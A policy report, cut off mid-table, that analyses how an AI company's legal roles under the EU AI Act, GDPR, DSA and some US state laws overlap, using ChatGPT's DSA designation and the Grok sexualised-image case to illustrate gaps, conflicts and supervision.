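# One AI firm with inconsistent legal roles under overlapping laws: gaps, conflicts and coordinated supervision

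## Why one AI company has several legal roles

A company that offers an AI product in the European Union comes under several laws at once, and each law assigns it a role, meaning a legal category defined by that law. A company that trains a model and sells a chatbot built on it can be a "provider" under the EU AI Act, a "controller" under data protection law and an "intermediary" under the Digital Services Act, all for the same chatbot. The company's duties under each law depend on its role. In this report, a regime is a law or set of laws together with the authority that enforces it.

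### The three main EU regimes

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, protects health, safety and fundamental rights against harmful effects of AI. Its duties attach to a product, which is an AI system or model that someone puts on the EU market. The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models (those able to do a wide range of tasks) and some AI systems, while national market surveillance authorities supervise the other systems. The EU amended the act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually called the AI Omnibus. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendments took effect on 27 July and, among other things, postponed the duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants.

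The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), protects people's personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. Its duties apply to each use of data separately, so storing a conversation and training a model on it count as two uses, even within the same product. National data protection authorities enforce the GDPR and issue common guidance through the European Data Protection Board (EDPB).

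The Digital Services Act (DSA) has applied in full since February 2024. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) describe its aim as a "safe, predictable and trusted online environment". It mainly addresses illegal content and the wider social effects of online services. Its duties apply to individual services that handle information supplied by other people. The Commission shares enforcement with a national authority in each member state, the Digital Services Coordinator.

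The EU AI Act and the GDPR can both apply to a company headquartered in California. The AI Act covers providers that put a system or model on the EU market, wherever they are based, and the GDPR covers companies outside the EU that offer goods or services to people inside it.

### Five roles, and some others

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the amended act, contains the definitions now in force. A provider is whoever develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name, for payment or free of charge. A deployer is whoever uses an AI system under its own authority in a professional activity. The AI company becomes a deployer when its support staff use its own chatbot to answer customers. A person who uses the chatbot for private purposes is neither a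 provider nor a deployer.

Under the GDPR, a controller decides why and how personal data are used, and a processor uses them on the controller's behalf. One company is often both. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) names the company's Irish subsidiary as controller for people in the European Economic Area, but the policy does not cover content that OpenAI handles on behalf of business customers. For that content, OpenAI (2025) has a data processing addendum, which is a contract between a controller and its processor. Since July 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Sites Data Processing Addendum* (2026) has also covered individual subscribers who publish a website through ChatGPT and collect personal data from its visitors. A company's role therefore depends on the particular use of data. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a consultation draft,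 apply the same approach to the collection of training data. The authorities would judge case by case who is a controller, a joint controller or a processor in each operation.

Under the DSA, an intermediary offers a service that transmits, stores or helps people find information supplied by others. *Other intermediary services*, a guide from the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, gives examples ranging from internet service providers to app stores and social media. The DSA's term is "provider of intermediary services", which can be confusing because a "provider" in that sense need not have built any AI.

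Several American states also put duties on the "developer" of an AI model. Under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law meant to keep digital markets open to competitors, the Commission can designate a very large company as a "gatekeeper". Alphabet, which owns Google and develops the Gemini models, is both a gatekeeper and a controller. When the Commission proposed terms on which Alphabet must share search data with rival search engines, the EDPB's chair, Anu Talus (2026), welcomed the premise that Alphabet and each rival would be separate controllers of the personal data involved. An AI company whose model runs inside a bank's systems is also a supplier to that bank, which makes it of interest to financial supervisors. A company that sells shares to the public is an issuer of securities. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, took a step towards becoming one when it announced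 that it had submitted a draft registration statement to the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

A company can hold these roles at the same time. Article 2 of the EU AI Act does not change the DSA's rules on intermediary liability or, apart from two narrow provisions, the GDPR. The DSA and the GDPR have equal rank, and the EDPB (2026) reported that respondents to its consultation welcomed confirmation of this. So a company that shows it is an intermediary under the DSA may still be a controller under the GDPR, and one that has met all its duties as a provider under the AI Act may still be in breach of the other two laws.

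### A chatbot with web search and stored conversations

An AI company might train its own general-purpose model, offer the public a chatbot built on it, and also sell businesses access. The chatbot can search the web, and it stores each user's conversations so the user can return to them.

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, the Digital Services Act (DSA) category for search services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU (*Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*). According to Hajdari (2026), in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, it was the first AI chatbot to come under these rules. The Commission reasoned that ChatGPT is a "hybrid service" that counts as a search engine because it answers prompts partly by searching the web. Anthropic's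 *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) also treats Claude.ai as a mixed service. It covers content moderation only in the parts of Claude.ai that fall within the DSA, and Anthropic says there that the official reporting templates do not always suit a service of this kind.

For the example company, the roles divide roughly as follows.

| What the company does | Regime | Role | Who checks |
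|---|---|---|---|
| Markets the model and the chatbot under its own name | EU AI Act | Provider | AI Office; national market surveillance authorities for some systems |
| Uses the chatbot in its own customer support | EU AI Act | Deployer | National market surveillance authority or AI Office |
| Stores private users' conversations and trains on them | GDPR | Controller | Data protection authority |
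| Handles conversations for a business customer | GDPR | Processor, as a rule | Data protection authority |
| Finds web pages in answer to users' queries | DSA | Intermediary | Digital Services Coordinator; also the Commission once the service is designated as very large |

Judging whether the public is safe takes more than a list of roles. One has to start from a particular harm and ask who must prevent it and who checks that they do.

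Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a colleague and asks the chatbot to turn it into a realistic nude image. Under a ban added by the AI Omnibus, a provider may not market a system if such images are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent them. The user, acting privately, is not a deployer and has no role under the EU AI Act, although criminal law may well apply. The company therefore has the duty to prevent the harm, and the authorities under the EU AI Act check that it does so. The recitals to the AI Omnibus also suggest that a provider who keeps control of the system through a web interface may have to follow up misuse, in full compliance with data protection law. That means looking at what users have typed and uploaded. Because this is a use of personal data, the company answers for it as a controller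 to a different authority.

Now suppose that over several weeks the chatbot's replies deepen a user's despair. If the Commission has designated the service under the DSA, the company must assess and reduce systemic risks to its users' mental well-being, and the Commission can investigate the functions behind the service. A smaller rival whose chatbot used the same model and behaved the same way would not have that duty under the DSA. Even for the designated service, it is unsettled how far a law about information provided by other people applies to text the model generates. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect many of the questions raised by the designation to be answered only as the Commission supervises the service.

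In the rest of this report, safety accountability means that an identifiable firm must answer to an identifiable authority for preventing a given harm. The test applies separately to each harm, so even a company that deals with many regulators may be accountable for nude images but not for harm to a despairing user.

A gap is a harm for which no single regime gives the firm a role, imposes a duty on it and provides an authority able to act. A company may clearly be the provider of a system but owe few duties because the system is not high-risk. A duty may also exist before the authority is ready. For example, the AI Omnibus gives the late establishment of national governance frameworks as one reason for amending the EU AI Act.

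A conflict exists when one firm has two duties and cannot fully meet both. This definition is strict because many duties are merely awkward or expensive to combine, and companies have an interest in claiming that the expensive combinations are impossible.

### Three things that "inconsistent roles" can mean

Complaints that the EU's digital laws treat AI companies inconsistently run together situations that call for different remedies.

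Complaints about a company's inconsistent legal roles are often only about its having different names under different laws. This is to be expected, because legislators wrote the laws to settle different questions. *EU AI Act* (Fazlioglu, 2026) describes the EU AI Act as product safety regulation and the GDPR as a law that directly enshrines individual rights, and finds overlap and some "tension and inconsistency" between them. The different names may do no harm in themselves, just as a shopkeeper can be an employer in labour law and a taxpayer in tax law. Sometimes the duties even support each other. According to the EDPB's guidelines on the DSA and the GDPR, a very large platform that collects no more personal data than it needs, as the GDPR requires, may thereby reduce the systemic risks that it must manage under the DSA. Problems arise when no role covers a harm. The next section, "How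 each law decides what the company is", sets out the legal tests, and "Harms that no role covers" discusses the gaps.

The duties that come with two roles can also clash. For example, a user may ask the company to delete a conversation that the company wants to keep as evidence of abuse. OpenAI's privacy policy provides for deletion within 30 days but allows longer retention for security, safety or legal reasons, so this case looks manageable and is probably a tension, not a conflict in the strict sense. Other cases are harder. Graux, Garstka and colleagues (2025), in *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework*, a study for the European Parliament, find it unclear how a company should honour requests to correct or erase personal data embedded in a model. They conclude that each law is well targeted on its own, but that together the laws often impose duplicative,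 inconsistent or unclear requirements on the same firms, and they recommend defining the roles more clearly. The study predates the July 2026 amendments, and the Parliament's industry committee commissioned it with competitiveness in mind, so it is better evidence of burdens on companies than of danger to the public. The section "Duties that pull against each other" examines which clashes are real conflicts.

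The last meaning concerns the company's own conduct. Suppose the example company, seeking an intermediary's limited liability, tells one authority that its chatbot only helps users find what other people have published. It tells another authority that the model composes new text and does not reproduce anyone's data. These statements would contradict each other even if the laws were compatible. Anthropic treats some Claude.ai features as covered by the DSA and others as outside it, which is not a contradiction of this kind. It would become one if Anthropic divided the features differently for another regulator, and a regulator that receives only its own filings would have little chance of noticing. The section "When a company describes itself differently to different authorities" discusses this problem.

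## How each law decides what the company is

Under the EU's three main laws, a company's role depends on facts about what it does: whose name a model carries, who chose how to use a set of conversations, and who supplied the information that a service stores or finds. In most cases no authority grants the role, so it can change without any formal step, for instance when a customer retrains a model. The main exception is the top tier of the DSA, which a service enters only by a decision of the European Commission.

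### The EU AI Act: whose name is on the product

The AI Act has separate rules for a model and for a system built on it. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, a compliance guide for companies that build AI agents, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) note that when an agent runs on someone else's model, the agent and the model are regulated separately, and different legal entities may be responsible for them. A company that trains a model and builds its own chatbot on it is the provider of both, with separate duties for each.

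A model's classification depends first on how much computation went into training it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, the usual measure of computation) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. These criteria are indicative, with exceptions in both directions. Above 10²⁵ operations, the act presumes that the model matches the most advanced ones, and its provider must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", the large-scale dangers that come with such capabilities. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross this line. It may argue that its model is an exception, but it cannot rely on safeguards to do so, because a highly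 capable model with good safeguards still poses systemic risk that its provider must keep managing (European Commission, 2025).

If a company commissions a model from a contractor and markets it under its own name, the company, not the contractor, is the provider. A developer that uploads its model to another firm's online repository remains the provider. For a consortium, the Commission usually treats the coordinator as the provider.

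A company becomes a provider when it first supplies the model on the EU market. Supply includes access through an API (an interface through which other software calls the model), a download, a website chatbot or a mobile app. Internal use also counts if the company needs the model to provide a product or service to others, or if the use affects people's rights. A company that keeps its strongest model in-house may therefore already be that model's provider, for example if it uses the model to decide which users to ban.

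If a developer outside the EU supplies a model to another firm abroad, and that firm builds the model into a system for the EU market, the Commission also regards the developer as the model's provider. The developer can avoid this by clearly and unequivocally excluding the EU from the uses its licence permits. The firm that built the system then becomes the provider of both the system and the model, and takes on the model duties even though it may know little about how the model was trained.

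The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines mentions two limits. The guidelines are not binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, and they apply only to that act. The Commission still bases its enforcement on them, and it has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2026.

### When a customer becomes the provider of a system

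Under Article 25 of the act, which Osborne Clarke reproduces as amended, a customer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one already on the market, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. A substantial modification is a change that the original provider did not plan for and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose.

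Suppose a recruitment agency buys access to the example company's chatbot and uses it to rank job applicants. The agency has given an ordinary system a high-risk purpose, so it becomes the provider of the resulting system. The AI company stops being the provider of that specific system, though it remains the provider of the ordinary chatbot and the underlying model. This outcome depends on how the AI company describes the chatbot, because the act defines a system's "intended purpose" by the provider's instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. If the AI company's advertising recommends the chatbot for ranking applicants, the agency has not changed the intended purpose, and the AI company is itself the provider of a high-risk system.

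In the AI Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council spelled out that the original provider must give its successor adequate technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and provide targeted technical access for testing. These duties do not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Read literally, this exemption covers the whole paragraph, including the sentence that releases the original provider from its role, although the words that follow mention only the duty to cooperate. A company that writes the prohibition into its terms of service probably expects to avoid that duty without becoming the provider again.

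Under another paragraph of Article 25, when a company supplies a model or tool for someone else's high-risk system, it and the system's provider must agree in writing on what information, technical access and other help the supplier will give. A prohibition in the terms of service does not remove this requirement. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not.

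None of these rules affects the recruitment agency yet. The AI Omnibus postponed the part of the act that contains Article 25 until 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The AI Office was still drafting guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the supply chain when the think tank CERRE published *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* in June 2026.

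### When a customer becomes the provider of a model

The AI Act does not specify when someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model. The European Commission considers that this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicator of such a change is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

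If the original model took 6×10²⁵ operations to train, a company that modifies it becomes a provider when the modification takes more than 2×10²⁵. Often the modifier will not know the original figure. If it cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of the general threshold. For a model with systemic risk, that threshold is 10²⁵, so the substitute is about 3.3×10²⁴, six times lower than the true line in this example. A developer that keeps its training figures secret can therefore cause its customers to become providers after using less computation.

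The Commission chose a relative threshold because the computation needed for a given change grows with the size of the model. A fixed number would have covered small changes to large models and missed large changes to small ones. A modifier above the threshold has to document only its own modification and the data it used. But if the model has systemic risk, the modifier takes on the full duties to notify the Commission and to assess and reduce risk. The Commission reasons that the original provider could not reasonably foresee what so large a modification would do.

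In 2025 the Commission expected few modifications to reach the threshold and described the criterion as mainly forward-looking. Computation is also an uncertain guide to danger, because retraining a model only to stop it refusing dangerous requests may need little computation. Whoever does this will probably stay below the threshold and outside the role.

It can also be unclear who has modified a model. Many customers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own examples) through the developer's API and never hold its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The Commission judges such cases individually and regards control of the weights as an important factor, so a customer that fine-tunes through an API may never become the model's provider, however much computation it buys.

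### The GDPR: who decides why and how

A controller decides the purpose and essential means of using data, but need not settle every other detail. According to CNIL, the French data protection authority, the essential means include the type of data, the people they concern, how long they are stored, who receives them, and the hardware, software and security. A company that trains a chatbot's model on public web pages is the controller for that use because it chose the purpose and the data. Whoever first published the data is in principle a separate controller, responsible for the publication but not the training.

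CNIL also gives the example of a video streaming service that reuses its customer records to train a recommendation system. It treats the training as a new use, for which the service is the controller. By the same reasoning, an AI company is the controller both for storing private users' conversations and for training on them. No one else could be the controller, because the GDPR does not apply to people who use data for purely personal purposes.

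The AI company is usually a processor when it serves business customers. If an insurer sends its clients' letters to the model for summarising, the insurer has decided on the purpose and chosen the data, and the AI company follows its instructions under a contract. The AI company does choose the hardware, the software and much of the security, which on CNIL's list would point towards its being a controller. The EDPB's 2020 guidelines on controllers and processors are looser. Under them, a controller may leave practical matters to its processor, including the choice of particular hardware or software and detailed security measures. The EDPB's reading fits the way companies sell access to models, and without it few of them would count as processors.

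Under Article 28(10) of the GDPR, a processor that determines the purposes and means of a use of personal data breaks the law and counts as the controller for that use. If the AI company kept the insurer's letters and trained its next model on them without instructions, it would be a controller for the training and still a processor for the summaries. A contract calling it a processor would not change this, because authorities judge the role by what the company did.

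The GDPR and the AI Act can place the main responsibility for the same fine-tuning run on different firms. Suppose the insurer fine-tunes the company's model on its own claims files through the API. CNIL regards a firm as a controller if it retrains an existing model for its own purpose with a dataset it put together itself. The insurer is therefore the controller for the fine-tuning, and the AI company is most likely its processor. Under the AI Act, however, the AI company remains the provider of the model, because the insurer uses far less than a third of the original training computation and never holds the weights.

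### The DSA: whose information it is

The DSA distinguishes three kinds of intermediary. A "mere conduit" transmits information, a caching service keeps temporary copies to speed up transmission, and a hosting service stores information at a user's request. A hosting service that also spreads users' information to the public is an online platform. The category affects both a service's duties and its liability. Under the hosting exemption, a service is not liable for users' illegal content that it does not know about.

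The DSA defines an online search engine as an intermediary service that lets users search, in principle, all websites on any subject and returns results in any format. The definition does not specify which of the three kinds of intermediary service a search engine is. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) argues that search engines are hosting services because they store users' queries to improve and personalise results and because several provisions of the DSA treat search engines and platforms together. Scholars disagree on this. During the negotiations the Council, which represents the member states' governments, wanted to list search engines separately and apply the liability rules for caching to them, but the final text does neither.

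A chatbot that searches the web fits the definition of a search engine quite well, because it can draw on websites in general and a written answer with links is a result in "any format". According to Recital 119 of the AI Act, a chatbot may serve as a search engine if it searches, in principle, all websites and combines the results into a single answer.

The case is weaker when the chatbot answers from its training alone. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that it still belongs in the category because it meets the same need for information and its parameters work somewhat like an index. This stretches the definition a long way, since the chatbot searches no websites when it answers. They accept that nobody can trace knowledge stored in this form to particular sources, whereas search engine users normally can trace what they find.

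The platform category becomes relevant when a service lets users publish something. ChatGPT's custom GPTs are versions of the chatbot that users configure and can share with others. Lorente and Gardhouse see them as the feature that makes ChatGPT resemble an online platform, but note that nobody outside OpenAI knows how many people use them.

The strictest duties have a threshold of 45 million users. For a search engine, the DSA counts people who submit a query and see information that the service has indexed and presented. Applying this to ChatGPT takes some judgement, because the software often determines automatically whether to search the web. Lorente and Gardhouse cite an estimate that it searches for 46 percent of queries. The company therefore has to work out which of its users count, and the authorities start from its figure.

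### The designation of ChatGPT

Search engine providers must publish their average monthly users in the EU at least every six months, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explains. OpenAI's early figures for ChatGPT's search function were below the threshold. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU* gives 11.2 million as of October 2024 and 41.3 million for the six months to March 2025. The next figure, for the six months to September 2025, was 120.4 million.

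The Commission then took about ten months to act. *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law* (Brandstätter, 2026) reports that it was still assessing the service in late April 2026, when OpenAI published a new figure of about 159 million users. The difficulty was deciding which category ChatGPT belonged in. Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* quotes a Commission source who compared ChatGPT to a search engine because it can send users to websites, and said the conclusion would have been different for a chatbot inside a social network, such as Grok. Two chatbots with similar abilities can therefore have different roles under the DSA because of where their owners have placed them.

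The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, when it also designated the discussion site Reddit and the gaming service Roblox as very large online platforms. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* puts the number of designated services at 28. The Commission based ChatGPT's designation on OpenAI's own count of 159.1 million average monthly users of its search function in the six months to March 2026. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* ranks that figure well below Google Search's and above Bing's.

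The Commission's reasoning, given in a single paragraph, was that ChatGPT is a "hybrid service". Six months earlier, Lorente and Gardhouse had used "hybrid" more broadly, for a service that is both a search engine and a platform and should meet the duties of both. The Commission did not go that far, and ChatGPT is not a very large online platform. *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026) calls the choice of category the more unusual part of the decision, because search-engine duties now apply to a system that generates its answers.

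Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the Commission, and OpenAI in its transparency reports, had treated ChatGPT as a search engine since 2024, under the general duties that apply to search engines of any size. The designation moved it to the top tier. The next section considers how far the top-tier duties apply to the chat function when no search takes place.

OpenAI has four months from notification, until January 2027, to comply. It must assess and reduce the systemic risks of its service and algorithms. These risks cover the spread of illegal content and negative effects on minors, users' physical and mental well-being, fundamental rights, elections and public security. It must also undergo independent audits and give vetted researchers access to data. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that OpenAI will also need a public archive of advertisements, because it has announced advertising in ChatGPT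 across Europe. If the service uses recommender systems, it must offer an option that does not rely on profiling. Breaches can lead to a fine of up to 6 percent of global annual revenue, according to the trade publication Search Engine Journal.

Under the DSA, the Commission must end a top-tier designation if the service stays below 45 million users for an uninterrupted year. OpenAI reports on its help page *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* that ChatGPT search averaged 185.6 million monthly users in the six months to 30 September 2026, more than four times the threshold.

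### Which company in the group holds the role

Duties fall on individual legal entities, and an AI company is usually a group of several. OpenAI's Irish subsidiary is the controller named in the company's privacy policy and also publishes the user count under the DSA. Under the AI Act, a model's provider can be a parent company in California, as long as it appoints an authorised representative in the EU before supplying the model there.

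A corporate group has some freedom to assign these roles, but it cannot do so simply by naming a subsidiary. If staff in California choose the training data, the parent is likely to be a controller for the training, alone or jointly, regardless of the privacy policy. Where decisions are made also affects which authority supervises the company. A company with its main establishment in one EU country deals mainly with that country's data protection authority. According to the EDPB's Opinion 04/2024, an EU headquarters counts as the main establishment only if it makes the decisions about the data and has the power to carry them out. Otherwise, each national authority can act on its own.

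The AI Omnibus reduces the effect of such divisions under the AI Act. It gives the AI Office exclusive supervision of a system built on a general-purpose model when the same provider, or providers in the same undertaking, developed both. An undertaking in EU law is an economic unit that can include several companies, so this rule still applies when one subsidiary develops the model and another develops the chatbot. Exceptions include systems in products under other EU safety laws, critical infrastructure, and some systems that police, border authorities or financial institutions provide. The AI Office also supervises any AI system that is part of a very large platform or search engine, even if an unrelated firm provides the model. A designation under the DSA can therefore change a company's supervisor under the AI Act without changing its role under that Act.

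The table below applies the tests to the example company. In this example, a parent in California trains the model and owns the brand. An Irish subsidiary contracts with European customers and decides how the consumer service uses their data. Users can also build and share their own bots.

| What the company does | EU AI Act | GDPR | DSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains the model | Provider of the model once it is on the EU market: parent. AI Office | Controller: parent, if it chooses the data. National data protection authorities | No role |
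| Offers consumer chat | Provider of the system: parent. AI Office | Controller: Irish subsidiary. Irish Data Protection Commission | Unsettled, perhaps hosting service for stored conversations: Irish subsidiary. Coimisiún na Meán |
| Searches the web for users | Provider of the system: parent. AI Office | Controller: Irish subsidiary. Irish Data Protection Commission | Search engine: Irish subsidiary. Coimisiún na Meán, and the Commission after designation |
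| Lets users share their own bots | Provider of the underlying system: parent. AI Office. From December 2027, a maker who gives a bot a high-risk purpose can become its provider | Controller for user accounts, and possibly processor for data that a maker collects through a bot: Irish subsidiary. Irish Data Protection Commission | Hosting service, probably an online platform: Irish subsidiary. Coimisiún na Meán |
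| Sells businesses access by API | Provider of the model: parent. AI Office. The customer is the provider of a system it builds and markets, under its national authority | Processor, as a rule: Irish subsidiary. Irish Data Protection Commission | Usually no role |

Under the DSA, the Irish subsidiary is responsible for the risks of a service whose model the parent designs. The Irish media regulator, or the Commission after designation, will therefore question the subsidiary about safety decisions that people in California made. Harmful shared bots complicate this further, because the bot's maker, the subsidiary and the parent may each have a different legal role for the same bot.

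### The United States: size, and who created the content

Several American states define the developer's role by size. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act defines a "frontier developer" as a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. It is a "large frontier developer", with heavier duties, if it and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same two thresholds, and Illinois adopted a similar law in July 2026.

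The EU's threshold for systemic risk is 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's, and it involves no revenue test. A well-funded start-up with a very large model and few sales would have the full systemic-risk duties in the EU but only the lighter ones in California. Its duties in California could change each January with the previous year's revenue. Because California's revenue test includes affiliates, a large group cannot avoid the heavier duties by placing its laboratory in a small subsidiary.

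In American federal law, liability for online content depends largely on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. An online service is not liable as the publisher of information supplied by another "information content provider", a term that covers anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a federal appeals court held that a flat-sharing site lost this protection where it required users to answer discriminatory questions, because it had helped develop the unlawful content.

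An AI company has a good claim to Section 230 protection for a post or bot description that a user wrote, but a much weaker one for text that its own model composed. At oral argument in *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated content goes beyond selecting or analysing other people's material and so falls outside Section 230, though the Supreme Court decided the case without ruling on the point. Courts usually apply Section 230 to each piece of content separately, so a company that hosts a user's bot could be protected for the instructions the user wrote but not for the replies its model gives.

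## Harms that no role covers

A company can hold half a dozen legal roles and still cause a harm that no authority can pursue. To close such a gap, a single regime must supply the role, the duty, and an authority with the power and information to enforce that duty. An authority that knows a chatbot well from its own work can do little if the relevant duty belongs to a law it does not enforce.

### Conversations without a web search

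ChatGPT's DSA designation rests on the people who use its search function, who are only some of its users in the EU, as Vermeulen and Lemoine point out. The strictest DSA duties clearly protect someone who asks ChatGPT for news about an election and receives a summary of web pages. It is less clear that they protect someone who spends weeks describing their despair to a model that never runs a search.

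Other laws do give the company a role towards this second user, but the duties are limited. Under the EU AI Act, the provider must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI. The act also bans systems that cause significant harm by using manipulative techniques or exploiting vulnerabilities such as age or disability. A model that agrees too readily with a despairing user may do neither. The GDPR mostly governs what the company does with the conversation afterwards, such as how long it keeps it. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will let people claim compensation from software makers, including for medically recognised psychological harm, for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. However, this right to sue after an injury does not make any authority responsible for checking the chatbot beforehand.

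The DSA could fill this gap through Article 34, which requires the provider of a designated service to assess systemic risks from the design or functioning of the service "and its related systems". Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as a related system, and the product's design supports this. Users chat and search in the same window, and the software often decides whether a question needs a search. If OpenAI assessed only the replies that drew on the web, it would have to separate them from other replies in the same conversation.

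The objection to a broad reading of "related" is that it would undo the limits of the categories by which the DSA designates services. The Commission designated Snapchat for its social networking component and not for its messaging service, although both are in the same app. If sharing an app with a designated service were enough to make a service "related", Snapchat's private messages would be covered too.

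Vermeulen and Lemoine also argue, more narrowly, that Article 34 allows scrutiny of the model even if chat is not a related system, because the way a company trains and uses a model affects the quality of the information that search users see. That scrutiny could cover the training data and the way ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites sources. It would help with a misleading answer about an election, but much less with the despairing user, whose conversation contains no search results. OpenAI's first risk assessment will show which reading the company has adopted, and access to data will give vetted researchers some means of checking what the assessment left out.

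### Duties that have not started

Sometimes the role is clear but the duty is not yet in force. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants is the provider of a high-risk system under the EU AI Act. The act will require it to manage the system's risks, use suitable training data, keep records and make human oversight possible. The AI Omnibus postponed these duties, like the supply-chain rules in Article 25, to December 2027 for recruitment and to August 2028 for AI in products under other EU safety laws. The European Parliament and Council explained that the technical standards and national authorities were behind schedule.

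The wait will be longer for some systems. A high-risk system on the market before its deadline may stay there without the new duties until its design changes significantly. According to the recitals (the explanatory paragraphs that precede a law's articles), this also covers later copies of the same type and model. A company could launch a ranking tool in November 2027 and sell unchanged copies to private employers for years. Few AI products stay unchanged that long, which limits the effect. But the rule gives companies a reason to delay any improvement big enough to count as a significant change, including one that would make the tool safer.

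The legislators saw a similar danger when they moved machinery out of the main part of the AI Act, so they instructed the Commission to write equivalent requirements into machinery law by August 2028 "to avoid a legal gap".

Other laws may still protect people when a duty is postponed. A rejected job applicant can rely on discrimination law and on the GDPR, which restricts solely automated decisions and requires an assessment of high-risk uses of personal data. In recruitment, however, the controller is usually the employer, so until December 2027 the employer will have most of the duties, while the AI company that knows how the tool works will have few.

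### When one law relies on another law's risk assessment

Recital 118 of the AI Act concerns AI systems and models built into very large platforms and search engines, which must already manage their risks under the DSA. A company that does so is presumed to fulfil the corresponding duties under the AI Act, unless significant systemic risks that the DSA does not cover "emerge and are identified" in the model. Under Recital 32 of the AI Omnibus, the "first point of entry" for assessing such an AI system is the company's DSA risk assessment, together with its measures to reduce the risks and the independent audit. The AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards.

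This arrangement spares a company from assessing the same risks twice, and it works if the DSA assessment examines the AI. But a platform might assess its recommendation feed and advertising and leave out its chatbot. The officials who enforce the DSA may ask the AI Office for an opinion, but nothing in such an assessment would prompt them to. The exception in Recital 118 would not help either, because it applies only once somebody has identified the risk.

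A careful DSA assessment can also miss things because it covers a service, so it need not examine what the same model does in a separate app or through an API. It also would not normally cover how well the developer protects the model's weights from theft. The AI Act requires this protection for models with systemic risk, and a company could hardly use Recital 118 to escape the duty, because the recital presumes only that the "corresponding" duties are fulfilled. The platform may also have bought the model from an unrelated developer and know little about its training, in which case the company with less knowledge of the model makes the first assessment.

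Recital 32 also restricts the sharing of evidence. Authorities may use information obtained under the DSA to enforce the AI Act, or the reverse, only if the company agrees. A DSA official who finds a defect in a model therefore cannot pass on the file for use in an AI Act case without the company's agreement. The AI Office can demand the same documents under its own powers, but it has to know which ones to request.

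Recitals guide the interpretation of a law but are not binding on their own, so a court could give these two less weight. The Commission will probably follow them when organising its work, and ChatGPT will be an early test. If OpenAI's first DSA assessment covers only search, supervision of the whole chatbot under the AI Act will start from an assessment of only part of it.

### Grok's sexualised images

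Grok is a group of AI models developed by Elon Musk's company xAI, and also the chatbot built on them. In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X could ask Grok to alter photographs of real people, including children, and it undressed them or put them in sexualised positions. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a figure from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, of at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images generated and spread on X.

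X and xAI belong to the same group but have different legal roles. X Internet Unlimited Company, a subsidiary in Dublin, runs the social network in Europe. Under the DSA it provides a very large online platform, and under the GDPR it answers to the Irish Data Protection Commission. xAI developed the model and the chatbot, so it is their provider under the AI Act. When the images appeared, the act gave providers no specific duty to prevent them, and the Commission could not yet enforce the act's duties on general-purpose models.

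People could also reach Grok in several ways. In mid-January, X announced that it had stopped the tool from putting real people in revealing clothing. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), the change reportedly applied to Grok's public replies on X but not to the Grok assistant inside X, and relied on blocking by location. On the morning of 15 January, users in the United Kingdom, France and Belgium could reportedly still generate images of real people in swimwear.

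By then the first authorities had acted. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator that enforces the Online Safety Act, contacted X on 5 January and opened an investigation a week later (Ofcom, 2026). Three more European authorities followed.

| Authority | Company and law | Opened | Last reported step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | X, under the Online Safety Act | 12 January 2026 | Narrowed the case on 14 October 2026; no provisional decision |
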